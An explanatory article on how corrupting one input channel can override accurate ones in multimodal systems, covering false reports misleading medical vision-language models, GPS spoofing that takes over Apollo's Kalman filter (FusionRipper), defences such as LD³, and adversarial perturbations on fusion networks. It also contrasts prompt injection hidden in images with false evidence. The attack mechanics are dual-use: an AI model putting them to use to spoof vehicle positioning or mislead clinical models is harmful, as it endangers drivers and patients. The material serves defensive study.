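# Modality skewing: how one corrupted input channel can outweigh accurate ones in a multimodal system

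## Input channels, fusion and how the weighing can be misled

Suppose a chest X-ray shows clear lungs, but the accompanying written report claims pneumonia. A program that takes both and must name one finding has to choose between them. Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?* starts from this case. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) turned it into a test. They took 240 cases from hospital records and rewrote the accompanying texts to point to the wrong finding.

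Programs of this kind are multimodal systems, which combine several kinds of input into one answer. Each kind of input is a channel, or modality, such as images, sound, text, laser scans or satellite position. Fusion is the step at which the system combines information from its channels. Two channels are in modality conflict when each alone supports a different answer, and arbitration is how the system settles which to follow. Some systems arbitrate with explicit weights, others through behaviour they learned in training. Modality skewing means corrupting one channel so that arbitration favours it over more accurate channels. In the X-ray case, the false report is the corrupted channel, and the skewing succeeds if the program answers "pneumonia". This is also a single-source attack, one that alters only one channel, because the image is unchanged.

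The same failure can happen without an attacker. Lee and colleagues point out that the text attached to an X-ray may be out of date, belong to another patient or come from a poor automatic summary. Designers cannot simply leave the text out, because radiologists normally read the clinical question and earlier reports along with the image, and this makes their readings more accurate. A system therefore has to use the text when it is right and disregard it when it is wrong, usually with only the inputs themselves to judge by.

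### Where the channels meet

The review *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning* describes the three standard types of fusion. In early fusion, the system joins its channels into one list of numbers, and a single model learns from that list. In middle fusion, which the review calls joint fusion, the networks that extract features from each channel train together with the part that combines them, so errors in the final answer change how the system extracts features from the image and the text. In late fusion, each channel has its own complete model, and the system combines only their predictions.

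Alfattni (2026), in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, describes early fusion as simple but sensitive to missing inputs and to differences in scale between features. Middle fusion can make the relevance of one region of an X-ray depend on the patient's history. Late fusion misses such connections but is easier to audit and can sometimes keep working when a channel drops out.

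The audit is easy because every step of the arithmetic is visible. In *When One Modality Sabotages the Others*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a late-fusion system for recognising emotions, in which text, sound, vision and a joint view each give every candidate label a confidence score. The system multiplies each score by a weight for its source, adds up the products and picks the label with the highest total. In the X-ray example, suppose the image model gives "clear" 70 points and "pneumonia" 20, while the text model gives them 5 and 95. If both weights are 1, the totals are 75 and 115, and the answer is pneumonia. An auditor can see from the scores that the text model decided the result, despite the equal weights, because it was more confident.

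Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for corrupted input by having each source rate the quality of its own input and weighting it accordingly. The ratings were a poor guide to whether a source was right, and using them did not raise accuracy overall. With GPT-5-nano on one set of television dialogues, the weighting lowered accuracy by eight points.

Multimodal language models, which take images, sound or video as well as text, have no such table of weights. An, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 125 of them in *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion*. In the most common design, an encoder turns the image into vectors, and a projection layer maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The resulting tokens, the units a language model processes, join the text tokens in a single sequence. Sound goes through the same steps. An and colleagues call this early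 fusion because it happens before the language model begins processing. Other designs, such as DeepMind's Flamingo, add image features inside the network's layers.

Attention then weighs the tokens, as *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes. The network computes a query vector q for the token it is processing. Every token it may draw on has a key vector k and a value vector v, and gets a score of q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in q and k. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors.

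Because the weights sum to one, raising one token's score lowers the weights of the others. If an image token has a score of 1 and a text token has a score of 2, their weights are 27% and 73%. If different wording raises the text token's score to 4, the image token's weight falls to about 5%, even though the image is unchanged.

One can print these weights, but every attention head in every layer has its own set, and no single weight represents the image's overall influence. Combining the weights doesn't give a clear answer either. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba. In its last layers, the average text token received 33 times as much attention as the average image token, but there were so many more image tokens that together they received 54% of the total. The same layers therefore seem to favor text heavily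 if attention is averaged per token, but the image slightly if it is totaled. In another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the researchers deleted 90% of the image tokens, keeping the most informative. The per-token ratio dropped from 15.6 to 3.5, while accuracy barely changed (33.2% before, 33.7% after). Wu and colleagues accordingly treat attention shares as a diagnostic and do not claim that they measure how much a channel matters to the answer.

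### The weighting rule and three ways to exploit it

For numerical measurements there is a textbook answer to how a system ought to weigh its channels. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, their errors are independent, and neither errs systematically in one direction. The most precise weighted average gives each reading a weight proportional to 1/variance, the variance being the square of the standard deviation σ:

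estimate = (A/σA² + B/σB²) / (1/σA² + 1/σB²)

Kalman filters, which many vehicles use to track their position, apply this weighting at every update, and people approximate it. In *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation*, ter Horst, Koppen and colleagues (2015) moved six volunteers sideways on a motorised sled in front of a simulated field of stars and asked them to compare distances. In some trials, the movement shown by the stars differed from the sled's by 5 cm. When the researchers scrambled more of the stars, the volunteers relied less on their eyes and more on their sense of balance, adjusting from one trial to the next much as the rule predicts.

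Suppose channel A correctly reads 0 and the corrupted channel B reads 10. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is 5. If B's claimed standard deviation is 0.1 instead, its weight is 100 against A's 1, and the estimate is 1000/101, or about 9.9. The reported uncertainty also shrinks. The variance of the combined estimate is 1/(1/σA² + 1/σB²), which gives a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the system reports 9.9 ± 0.1 when the true value is 0. This variance doesn't depend on the readings, so the reported uncertainty stays the same however far apart they are.

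The formula for the estimate has four inputs: two readings and two variances. If A's reading stays honest, three remain, and they are the three routes to skewing. An attacker can falsify B's content, inflate B's apparent reliability, or degrade its rival A. The third route needs B to be wrong already, through an accident or a second manipulation. Each of them can bring the estimate to 9.9:

| | A: reading, σ | B: reading, σ | Estimate | Gap between readings, in expected standard deviations |
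|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0, 1 | 10, 1 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Falsify B further | 0, 1 | 19.8, 1 | 9.9 | 14.0 |
| Inflate B's reliability | 0, 1 | 10, 0.1 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Degrade A | 0, 10 | 10, 1 | 9.9 | 1.0 |

*Decoding self-motion* (Sun, Chen and Zeng, 2026), a review of human perception, explains that the rule assumes both signals come from the same source, and that whether to combine them is a separate inference. A given mismatch is stronger evidence against a common source when both signals are precise. The last column of the table therefore divides the gap between the readings by √(σA² + σB²), the spread expected from noise alone. A system that checks for consistency before averaging would stop at a ratio of 14 or 10 but accept a ratio of 1 as ordinary noise. By this measure, degrading the accurate channel is the hardest route to detect from disagreement alone, though the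 noise in A may show up in other ways.

The second and third routes also depend on the system adjusting its weights according to reliability. Fixed weights prevent both, but they also prevent the system from relying less on a sensor that has really failed, which is why designers adjust the weights.

Language models receive no stated variance, so a text's reliability can be inflated only through whatever makes the text look dependable. *MC-CXR* hints at this. Each patient's false finding was the same in every document, but its effect varied greatly with the kind of document. Averaged over ten models, false preliminary notes overturned 78.1% of the answers that models had got right from the image alone, false earlier reports 60.9%, and false statements of the clinical question 45.6%. Lee and colleagues do not attribute this difference to authority, because they did not vary tone, formality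 and assertiveness separately. The difference may also have a simpler cause, since an earlier report describes an earlier X-ray and so contradicts the current image less directly than a note about that image.

The evidence for the third route is clearer. Pan and colleagues blurred photographs in steps and asked a Qwen3 vision-language model questions about them. As the blur increased, the model's accuracy from the image alone fell from 85% to 65%. When contradicting text accompanied the image, the share of answers that agreed with the image fell from 47% to 3%, and the share that agreed with the text rose from 42% to 85%. At the heaviest blur, the model could still answer about two-thirds of the questions from the image alone, but it almost never followed the image when the text contradicted it.

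A sound rule would produce some shift towards the text. Judging whether the shift is too large requires each channel's evidence strength, which is how far that channel alone moves the model towards an answer. Integration bias is any weight above or below what evidence strength explains. Answers such as "clear" and "pneumonia" cannot be averaged like sensor readings, so *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) makes the comparison by adding log-odds.

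### Measuring skewing: the flip rate

When channels conflict, a system may answer wrongly because it could never read the clean channel, even without the other one. The flip rate rules out most such cases. To measure it, evaluators first ask every question with the clean channel alone and keep the items that the system answers correctly. They then add the other channel and calculate the share of those answers that become wrong. If a model gets 85 of 100 X-rays right from the image alone, and 30 of those 85 wrong once a false report is attached, the flip rate is 30/85, or 35%. The 15 X-rays that the model misread from the start are excluded.

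This differs from the fall in accuracy, because an added channel can also correct mistakes. If the text corrected 5 of those 15, accuracy would fall from 85% to 60%, a loss of 25 points that hides some of the damage. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this point in *MoGround* about their own flip rates, which they measured with captions irrelevant to the question. Between 3.4% and 13.6% of correct image-only answers flipped, depending on the model. Replacing the caption with other text of the same length always lowered the rate, so the effect came from the caption's content and not just from a longer prompt.

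A flip rate needs a control condition because even true accompanying material can flip correct answers. In *MC-CXR*, it flipped 28.8% of them on average, partly, it seems, because genuine old reports do not always match the current finding. False preliminary notes flipped 78.1% of correct answers, compared with 13.3% for true ones.

A test of arbitration also requires a model that can do the task. *MC-CXR* offers twelve possible findings, so blind guessing would score 8.3%, and the ten models scored between 8.3% and 35.8% from the image alone. Meta's Llama-3.2-11B got 20 of 240 right, exactly what guessing would produce. If a lucky guess changes after a report is added, the change is not evidence about arbitration. The high flip rates in this test therefore include an unknown number of changed guesses as well as real overrides.

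A good score on questions about an image does not prove that the model used the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a medical model that saw only the text of 2,548 yes-or-no questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the multimodal systems. Four other systems did use the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the researchers replaced it with an X-ray that called for the opposite answer. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), swapping the image but not the text lowered the accuracy of Google's MedGemma only from 0.76 to 0.72, while changes to the text did far more harm across all the model families. Those models also did much worse with the image alone than with the text alone, so it may have been partly reasonable for them to rely more on the text.

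Across 14 models that take text, images and sound, *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) found that corrupted images lowered accuracy by 1.9 points more than missing images did, and corrupted sound by 2.7 points more than missing sound. The corrupted images and sound misled the models, but corrupted text was still better than none, lowering accuracy by 4.3 points less than missing text did.

A flip counts any wrong answer, but an attacker usually wants a particular one. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the system gives the answer the attacker chose. The two measures can differ widely. In *MC-CXR*, 74.6% of the answers that flipped under false text matched the finding the text implied. For answers that flipped under misleading visual material, such as another patient's X-ray or an arrow pointing to the wrong spot, the figure was only 17.6%, although Lee and colleagues allow that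 their visual cues may have been less specific. The test also forced a choice among the twelve findings, so the system could not abstain, that is, decline to answer because the channels do not support one answer. Abstaining might be the most sensible response to a clear X-ray paired with a report of pneumonia.

### Prompt injection and neighbouring terms

Skewing gives a model false evidence, whereas in prompt injection an attacker hides a command in material that the model is only supposed to read, and the model carries it out. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists commands hidden in images or sound separately from attacks that make a model weigh its inputs wrongly. For example, small print on an X-ray telling the model to answer "pneumonia" is an injection, while a sentence in the report that wrongly describes fluid in the left lung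 is false evidence. A defence against one may do nothing against the other, because a model that never obeys commands in a document must still take facts from it to make use of it. Some cases are hard to classify. "The image is of poor quality, rely on the report" is a claim about reliability that works like an order, and it is an example of the second route.

"Modality skewing" is not a settled term, and papers on closely related failures use several others. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias*, define modality bias as an imbalance that arises when some channels dominate training and others are underused. Wu and colleagues use "text dominance" for models that attend too much to text. Modality preference is how often a model follows a given channel when channels conflict. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) defines it as a probability, measured with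 text, image and sound that point to three different answers. All three are tendencies across many cases, and they exist whether or not anyone has corrupted an input. Modality sabotage is closer to skewing. Zhang and colleagues use the term for a single decision in which one channel is wrong with high confidence and makes the combined answer wrong too, whatever caused the channel's error.

The evidence suggests that a model's preference for one modality varies with the task and how it is tested. Megagon Labs tested six models on mismatched pictures and text and found that they mostly followed the text on easy problems and moved towards the picture on hard ones. When asked for the roots of a polynomial, models relied on the equation if it was a straight line and tended to rely on the graph if it was of third or fourth degree. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that the direction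 of preference shifts with the dataset, the order of the inputs and the make-up of the evidence, and concludes that preference is more an artifact of the test than a property of the model. A text preference measured on one set of questions is therefore a weak basis for predicting which channel an attacker would have to corrupt on another.

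## A forged GPS signal that takes over a car's position estimate

A self-driving car needs to know its position to within centimetres to stay in its lane. GPS alone cannot guarantee that, because buildings reflect its signals and the atmosphere delays them, so developers combine it with other sensors. GPS is also vulnerable to spoofing, in which an attacker broadcasts a stronger imitation of the signals to make the receiver calculate a false position. Many researchers expected the combination of sensors to defeat spoofing as well, because the accurate channels would outweigh the false one.

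Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested that expectation on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. Apollo's weights are explicit, so one can calculate when a false channel will outweigh the accurate ones. In this single-source attack, the researchers falsified the GPS position but left the laser scanner and motion sensors alone. They gave the false readings the median uncertainty of real ones, so the attack did not depend on making GPS seem more reliable than usual. It succeeded when the system happened to have little reliable evidence from its other sensors.

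### How the filter weighs a reading

Apollo uses a Kalman filter to combine its sensor readings, as did 14 of the 18 papers on this kind of localization that Shen and colleagues found at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019. The filter continually estimates the car's position, velocity and orientation, and the uncertainty of each. To illustrate in one dimension, let x be the car's estimated sideways position and P the variance of that estimate.

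The filter alternates between two steps. In the prediction step, it moves x forward using the acceleration and rotation that an inertial sensor measures, and it increases P, because small errors in those measurements add up. The update step follows when a position reading z arrives with its own variance R. The reading comes either from GPS or from software that matches laser scans to a stored map. The filter calculates a gain and uses it to correct the estimate:

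K = P/(P + R)

new x = x + K(z − x)

new P = (1 − K)P

This is the inverse-variance weighting described earlier, with the running estimate as one of the two channels. The larger P is compared with R, the closer the gain is to 1 and the more nearly the reading replaces the estimate. Every update also makes P smaller, even if the reading was false.

Before an update, the filter checks that the reading is plausible. It divides the squared gap between reading and estimate by the variance it expects that gap to have:

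χ² = (z − x)²/(P + R)

If the result is above 3.841, the filter treats the reading as an outlier and either discards it or uses only part of it. With normally distributed errors, about one genuine reading in twenty would exceed this limit. This chi-squared test compares each reading with the filter's own estimate, not directly with the other sensors, so an accurate reading can fail if the estimate is already wrong.

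### One forged reading, two outcomes

Suppose the car's true position and the estimate are both 0, and GPS and laser readings each have a variance of 0.01 m² (a standard deviation of 10 cm). An attacker sends a GPS signal with the largest error that will pass the test. The table shows the result for a filter with a small P, which engineers call confident, and for one with a large P.

| | Confident filter | Unsure filter |
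|---|---|---|
| P before the forged reading | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Largest GPS error that passes | 0.28 m | 1.00 m |
| Gain K | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Shift in the estimate | 0.14 m | 0.96 m |
| P after the forged reading | 0.005 | 0.0096 |
| χ² of a true laser reading | 1.3 | 47 |
| Laser reading | accepted | rejected |

The confident filter recovers quickly. The first true laser reading cuts the error from 14 cm to 9 cm. Apollo receives five laser readings for every GPS reading, and after five of them the error would be about 4 cm.

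In the unsure filter, the forged reading moves the estimate by almost a metre and cuts P from 0.25 to less than 0.01, so the filter now has a wrong position with a small stated uncertainty. The next laser reading is correct, but it lies 0.96 m from the estimate and scores 47, twelve times the limit, so the filter rejects it. The filter would accept it only if P grew back to about 0.23, but every further GPS reading that passes keeps P small. Those readings only have to be close to the estimate to pass, even as the estimate moves away from the true position, so the error can keep growing.

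Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. After a take-over, the outlier test, which is meant to reject bad readings, rejects readings from the accurate channel.

### How often it works in Apollo

The researchers first searched for the largest position error that spoofing could cause within ten seconds. They used a four-minute recording of sensor data from a car in Sunnyvale, California. At each GPS reading, they tried false offsets of up to 10 m, in steps of 4 cm, and kept the one that moved the position estimate furthest. Of these attacks, 71% moved the estimate by less than 50 cm. A deviation of about 90 cm takes a car off a local road, and one of about 2.4 m puts it in the opposite lane. On an artificial recording without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 7.6 cm.

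Fusion therefore does protect the car most of the time. But 14% of the ten-second windows in the real recording ended with an error of more than 2 m. In these windows the error grew exponentially, and Apollo's logs showed the laser readings failing the outlier test, as in the right-hand column of the table. (The researchers call these results an upper bound. Because their search picked the most damaging offset one reading at a time, a better-planned sequence might do more.)

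In the FusionRipper attack, the attacker adds a small false offset to the GPS position and increases it only after seeing signs that the filter is starting to follow it. The researchers tested the attack on six real recordings, one from Apollo and five from a South Korean dataset. They counted a success when the position estimate strayed far enough sideways to put the car off the road or in the oncoming lane. When the attack could last two minutes, it succeeded from at least 97% of starting points for the off-road goal and 91.3% for the oncoming-lane goal. On average it took less than 35 seconds.

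These rates are much higher than the ten-second results because the attacker can wait for a vulnerable window. If 14% of ten-second windows are vulnerable and the windows are independent, a two-minute period of twelve windows contains at least one vulnerable window 84% of the time. Both parts of the method matter. On the Apollo recording, the small constant offset alone succeeded in 14.1% of off-road attempts, the growing offset alone in 10.1%, and random false positions in 3.7%.

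The headline rates use the attack settings that worked best for each recording, which a real attacker would not know beforehand. With settings chosen on other recordings, average success was 84.2% for off-road attacks and 80.7% for wrong-way attacks. The Korean dataset lacked the map that Apollo needs to match laser scans, so the researchers gave the filter the car's true position as its laser reading, with a typical uncertainty. This made the attack harder because the laser position was always correct, but FusionRipper still overrode it.

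The researchers also attacked two filters built from public designs and succeeded every time on both. These results add little evidence, because random false positions also caused off-road deviations with those filters in more than 95% of attempts. Without any attack, their position estimates were off by more than a metre, compared with a reported 5.4 cm for Apollo's filter.

In most of these tests, the car in the recording did not react to the attack. A real car would steer to cancel the apparent error, so a false shift to the right would send it to the left. When the researchers connected Apollo's steering and adjusted the laser and motion data to match, the success rates on the Apollo recording were 97.0% for off-road attacks and 93.9% for wrong-way attacks, only slightly lower than before. In a simulator running the full Apollo system, the car hit a road barrier in one scene and a stop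 sign in another. Apollo's obstacle detection could not prevent the drift, because Apollo uses only its position estimate to judge whether it has left its lane. The researchers did not broadcast forged signals at a real self-driving car, for legal and cost reasons.

### Why the filter becomes unsure

From the filter's equations, Shen and colleagues derived four conditions that might allow a take-over: a large P at the start, a large uncertainty in the laser reading, a gap between the laser position and the estimate, and the car's own motion. In the Apollo recording, the first two correlated most strongly with take-overs, at 0.42 and 0.44, compared with 0.12 for the gap and 0.01 for motion. Those two correlations are moderate and come from only four minutes of driving, but they are consistent with the equations. A large P raises the gain for the forged reading, and an uncertain laser reading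 has too little weight to correct the resulting error.

Both conditions can occur without a fault. Rain, fog or an outdated map can worsen the fit between the laser scans and the map, which makes laser matching less certain. Noisy GPS readings a few seconds earlier can leave P large. The filter then gives more weight to whichever input seems relatively precise, which is the right response to ordinary noise. The attacker falsifies one channel and waits for the other to degrade by chance.

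*The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) disputes the earlier finding that motion does not matter. Its tests used artificial driving data without sensor noise, so that only the car's motion varied. The filter's gain for GPS position rose as the car accelerated harder, and the same false offset produced a larger error. Turning at a steady speed made little difference. In a separate test on Apollo that combined acceleration and turning, the forged GPS signal took over the position estimate in 16.7% of attempts.

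They attribute the effect to the prediction step, which uses acceleration and rotation to calculate how an error in one quantity spreads to the others. When acceleration and rotation change quickly, the sensors determine the car's position less well. The velocity that GPS reports also contributes. When the researchers removed it from the fusion, a false position produced the same excess error, about 17%, at every acceleration they tried. The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Shen and colleagues looked for a correlation in one recording of ordinary driving, and their noise-free test covered only a straight road at constant speed.

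Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that an attack timed to the car's motion succeeded in 82.0% of off-road attempts and 73.5% of wrong-way attempts on a Baidu recording, compared with 59.5% and 45.5% when they reran FusionRipper. They had added three times the normal amount of error to both attacks, but Shen and colleagues had also tried tripling the errors in 2020 and reported 84.3% and 74.2% for FusionRipper. The success rate evidently depends a good deal on the set-up, so the original 97% should not be read as the chance that an attack on a real car would work.

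The 2025 study also tested a real vehicle, a small chassis running Apollo 6.0 at up to 4 m/s on a road closed to the public, and it hit the curb. The researchers inserted the false positions into the vehicle's data instead of transmitting them. They note that Apollo kept the same fusion component from version 2.0 to version 10.0, so the 2020 results concern software that Baidu continued to use. There is no public information on whether other companies' cars have the same weakness. In Synced (2021), the FusionRipper team said it had warned 29 companies that were developing or testing self-driving vehicles, and that 17 had started to investigate and one was working on a fix.

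*Anomaly detection and secure position estimation* (2025) presents another GPS attack that passes the chi-squared test and drives a car off the road, along with a defence. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) works out when false satellite positions can pass the equivalent test on a drone. The test measures the gap between the drone's own position estimate and the satellite reading, which cannot exceed the largest error in the estimate plus the largest disturbance to the reading. A small gap does not prove that the position is right, because the estimate and the reading can be wrong in the same direction.

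### Forged positions outside the laboratory

GPS spoofing is common, especially at sea. Shen and colleagues cite a year-long investigation that counted 9,883 spoofing events in Russia from 2016 on, affecting 1,311 civilian vessels. Researchers have also spoofed drones, yachts and Tesla cars in demonstrations. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports on Georgia Tech research that identified 22 areas where spoofing is concentrated. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, opens its account with the MSC Antonia, a ship that ran aground off Jeddah in May 2025.

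A ship running aground does not prove that a false GPS signal took over a fused position estimate, as it did in Apollo. The receiver may have sent the false position straight to the chart display without any fusion, leaving the crew to weigh it against radar and the view from the bridge. Jamming is also a separate problem, because it removes the GPS channel without making it false. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes seven ships that were approaching the port of Long Beach late on 29 January 2026 when their crews made radio calls. The word "interference" could refer to either jamming or a false signal.

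Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) reports that the British government has told shipping to plan for disruption to satellite navigation and to practise using the alternatives. Such practice helps a crew, but a car without a driver needs an automatic check.

### Lane markings as a cross-check

Shen and colleagues suggested using the camera as a defense. Many ordinary cars already have lane detection, software that finds the painted lines and measures how far the car is from the middle of its lane. Self-driving systems such as Apollo did not use it for localization because it cannot determine where the car is on a map. But it can detect when the car leaves its lane, which is what the attack tries to cause.

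Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, built this defence and called it LD³. It calculates the car's distance from the lane centre twice, once from the fused position and a map and once from the camera, and keeps a running total S of the disagreement:

new S = max(0, S + |difference| − 0.6 m)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds 0.1 m. A single difference of more than 0.7 m is therefore enough to trigger it, while a difference of 0.65 m has to last for three comparisons. In normal driving, the two measurements always differed by at most 0.6 m.

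The researchers replayed 562 FusionRipper attacks, of which more than 98% would otherwise have succeeded. LD³ detected all of them and raised no false alarms. When it detected an attack, the position error was below half a metre on average, so the car had not yet touched a lane line. The perfect score is somewhat less convincing because the researchers chose the values 0.6 and 0.1 on the same recordings. Their replay also made the attack easier to detect, because they moved the fused position one way and the camera's measurement the other way by the same amount, which doubles the difference. In a car that had already steered back to what it took for the lane centre, the fused position would show no offset, and the difference would be only as large as the car's real drift.

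Tests in which the car steers for itself avoid this problem. The researchers ran Apollo through four driving scenarios in a simulator, ten times each, and LD³ detected every attack and stopped the car in its lane. Without the defence, the car fell off the road or hit a tree, a barrier or a lane divider. A full-sized test chassis, driven in a parking lot at 2 and 4 m/s, also stopped within 10 cm of the lane centre. But the lane positions in that test came from a map rather than a camera, so it tested the car's response more than its lane detection.

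The car's response to the alarm mattered as much as the alarm itself. On one highway recording, the researchers had the car brake hard after the alarm but keep steering by the fused position. The system detected every attack, but more than 75% still succeeded because a car at highway speed travels a long way before it stops.

LD³ therefore combines the camera and the fused position while the car brakes. An ordinary Kalman filter would weigh them by their reported uncertainties, which an attacker may be able to influence. LD³ instead adds up how far each source has recently placed the car from the lane centre and gives less weight to the one with the larger total. If the fused position's total is four times the camera's, the part of its variance based on that total is also four times as large. This limits how far either source can push the car in the few seconds before it stops, without having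 to establish which one is corrupted. With this response, none of the 562 attacks reached its goal. In four highway cases the car briefly crossed a lane line, but it was back inside when it stopped.

A cross-check is only useful if it does not fail at the same time as the system it checks. Shen, Luo and colleagues found that Apollo's laser matching barely depends on lane markings, so a faded line should not mislead both it and LD³. Intersections are a bigger problem because they often have no lane markings, and LD³ switches itself off there. The researchers calculate that this matters little, since only 15 of 1,813 starting points for an attack (0.8%) led to success on a stretch without markings. But they assume that attackers cannot predict when the filter will be vulnerable, so the true share could be higher. *The Ghost Navigator* found vulnerable moments when cars pull away from a standstill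 or accelerate out of a turn, and cars do both at intersections.

An attacker who knows the alarm's thresholds could also stay below them. According to the researchers, the car could then drift 0.7 m, or 0.99 m if this coincided with an average error in lane detection. They consider this safe because a car would have to drift 1.3 m to leave the local roads in their recordings. A drift of 0.9 m is enough on the narrowest city lanes, which the 2020 study used.

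The camera can be attacked as well. Sato, Wang and colleagues designed the reverse defence, LaneGuard, which uses maps and a rough position to detect attacks on lane detection. Each defence relies on the channel that the other protects, so attacking both channels at once would undermine them. Shen, Luo and colleagues leave that case out, arguing that such an attack does not yet exist and would be hard to carry out.

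### Checking motion and the signal itself

Some defences designed for drones predict the vehicle's position from its steering and speed, and raise an alarm if GPS disagrees. Shen, Luo and colleagues adapted one of these to cars and found it only slightly better than guessing. On one recording with many curves, the prediction was wrong by an average of 1.08 m after one second, and a smaller error than that can take a car out of its lane. An attack on a drone may aim for a deviation of about 50 m, which is far easier to detect.

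It would be better to reject the forged signal before it reaches the filter. Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026) review the options in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*. Receivers can check whether the satellite signals are consistent with one another, but a good forgery passes this test. They can look for unusually strong signals, but reflections in cities cause false alarms. Several antennas can show that all the signals come from one direction, though many vehicles don't have them. Europe's Galileo satellites now send authenticated signals, but the receivers in most self-driving vehicles on the road cannot process them. Even with authentication, an attacker can record genuine signals and replay them, as Shen and colleagues pointed out in 2020.

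Aldeen and colleagues' own detector uses a multimodal language model to describe what the car is doing, such as turning right, from the front camera and motion sensors. The system then compares this description with the movement that GPS implies. On drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, with simulated spoofing, trained models reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 94 to 95%, while untrained models scored 23 to 32%. The detector catches wrong turns, false stops and false movement. Slow drift, which FusionRipper uses, is outside its main scope. The model would still describe a car edging out of its lane as driving straight ahead.

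*High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) addresses drift by comparing the distance between successive GPS positions with the distance implied by the onboard motion sensors. Small mismatches accumulate as evidence over time. This avoids the main weakness of the chi-squared test, which checks each reading separately and accepts a long series of errors if each is small enough. The evidence has to accumulate quickly, though, because FusionRipper needed less than 35 seconds on average.

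## Small changes to one sensor input in trained fusion networks

Unlike Apollo, most systems that recognise objects, actions or emotions use a neural network that learns from examples how to combine its channels, and nobody can read the weighting from an equation. An attacker can still search for an input that skews the weighting. A change to one channel that a person would hardly notice can be enough, even if it doesn't contain plausible false information such as a wrong position.

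### The worst small change to one channel

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a neural network answer wrongly. Most early research on these attacks used networks that took a single image as input. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) perturbed one channel in networks with three input channels to test whether the two clean channels would keep the answer correct.

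Let f be a network with k channels, x₁ to x_k, and let y be the correct answer. A loss function L measures how wrong the network's output is. The single-source adversarial perturbation on channel i is the change δ that makes this loss as large as possible without exceeding a size limit ε:

δ⁽ⁱ⁾ = argmax L(f(x₁, …, xᵢ + δ, …, x_k), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The other k − 1 channels stay unchanged. To find δ, the researchers calculated how changing each number in the channel would affect the loss, moved every number slightly in the direction that raised it, cut back any change above the limit, and repeated this ten times. The calculation requires full access to the network. The limit for images was 8/256 or 16/256, depending on the task, so no pixel value moved by more than about 3% or 6% of its range. In text, they replaced one word per sentence.

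The experiments covered three tasks, each with its own network. The first network named the action in first-person kitchen videos from the frames, motion and sound. The second found cars, pedestrians and cyclists in street scenes from a camera image and two depth maps, one from a laser scanner and one calculated from a pair of cameras. The third used text, sound and video to classify film reviewers as positive or negative. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, the average precision for cars (a detection score from 0 to 100) and the percentage of reviews classified correctly.

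| Task | Attacked channel | No attack | Attacked | Attacked channel left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs in kitchen videos | Frames | 59.0 | 0.1 | 55.8 |
| | Motion | 59.0 | 0.2 | 50.0 |
| | Sound | 59.0 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Cars in street scenes | Camera | 93.5 | 14.3 | 90.4 |
| | Laser depth | 93.5 | 1.6 | 93.2 |
| | Stereo depth | 93.5 | 3.6 | 92.8 |
| Positive or negative reviews | Sound | 79.8 | 56.9 | 78.6 |
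| | Video | 79.8 | 51.2 | 73.4 |
| | Text | 79.8 | 39.5 | 69.8 |

The last column comes from separate networks that never received the attacked channel. The clean channels evidently held most of the information needed. A network without sound still got 53.9% of the verbs right, while the one given slightly altered sound got 0.1%. The results on the reviews look less dramatic only because guessing would score 50%, and the attack on text pushed the network below that.

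Noise and gaps can do similar damage without an attacker. *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) reports that partly corrupted radio-tag readings could hurt a fused model more than having no readings.

### Why the clean channels do not outvote the corrupted one

Fusion adds up the channels' scores, and nothing limits how large one channel's score can be, so one corrupted channel can outweigh two accurate ones. Suppose a system has three channels, and the two clean ones each favour the verb "cut" over "wash" by 4 points. If an attacker makes the third favour "wash" by 9, the total favours "wash" by 1.

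Yang, Lin and colleagues tested nearly this arrangement by training a separate network for each channel and averaging the outputs, with no limit on how far one channel could shift the average. Verb accuracy fell from 56.8% to below 0.5%, whichever channel they attacked. Giving each channel exactly one vote would cap its influence, but it would also discard information about how confident each prediction was. It would help only if the clean channels are usually right on their own.

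The more common design joins the features from all channels into one list, and the next layer computes weighted sums of that list. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which an attack shifts one image feature by Δ. A fused feature c then becomes c + wΔ, where w is the weight that connects the two. Every fused feature with a nonzero w changes, and the clean channels' contributions don't change to cancel the shift. In ordinary training data, the channels always describe the same scene, so the network isn't trained on channels that contradict each other.

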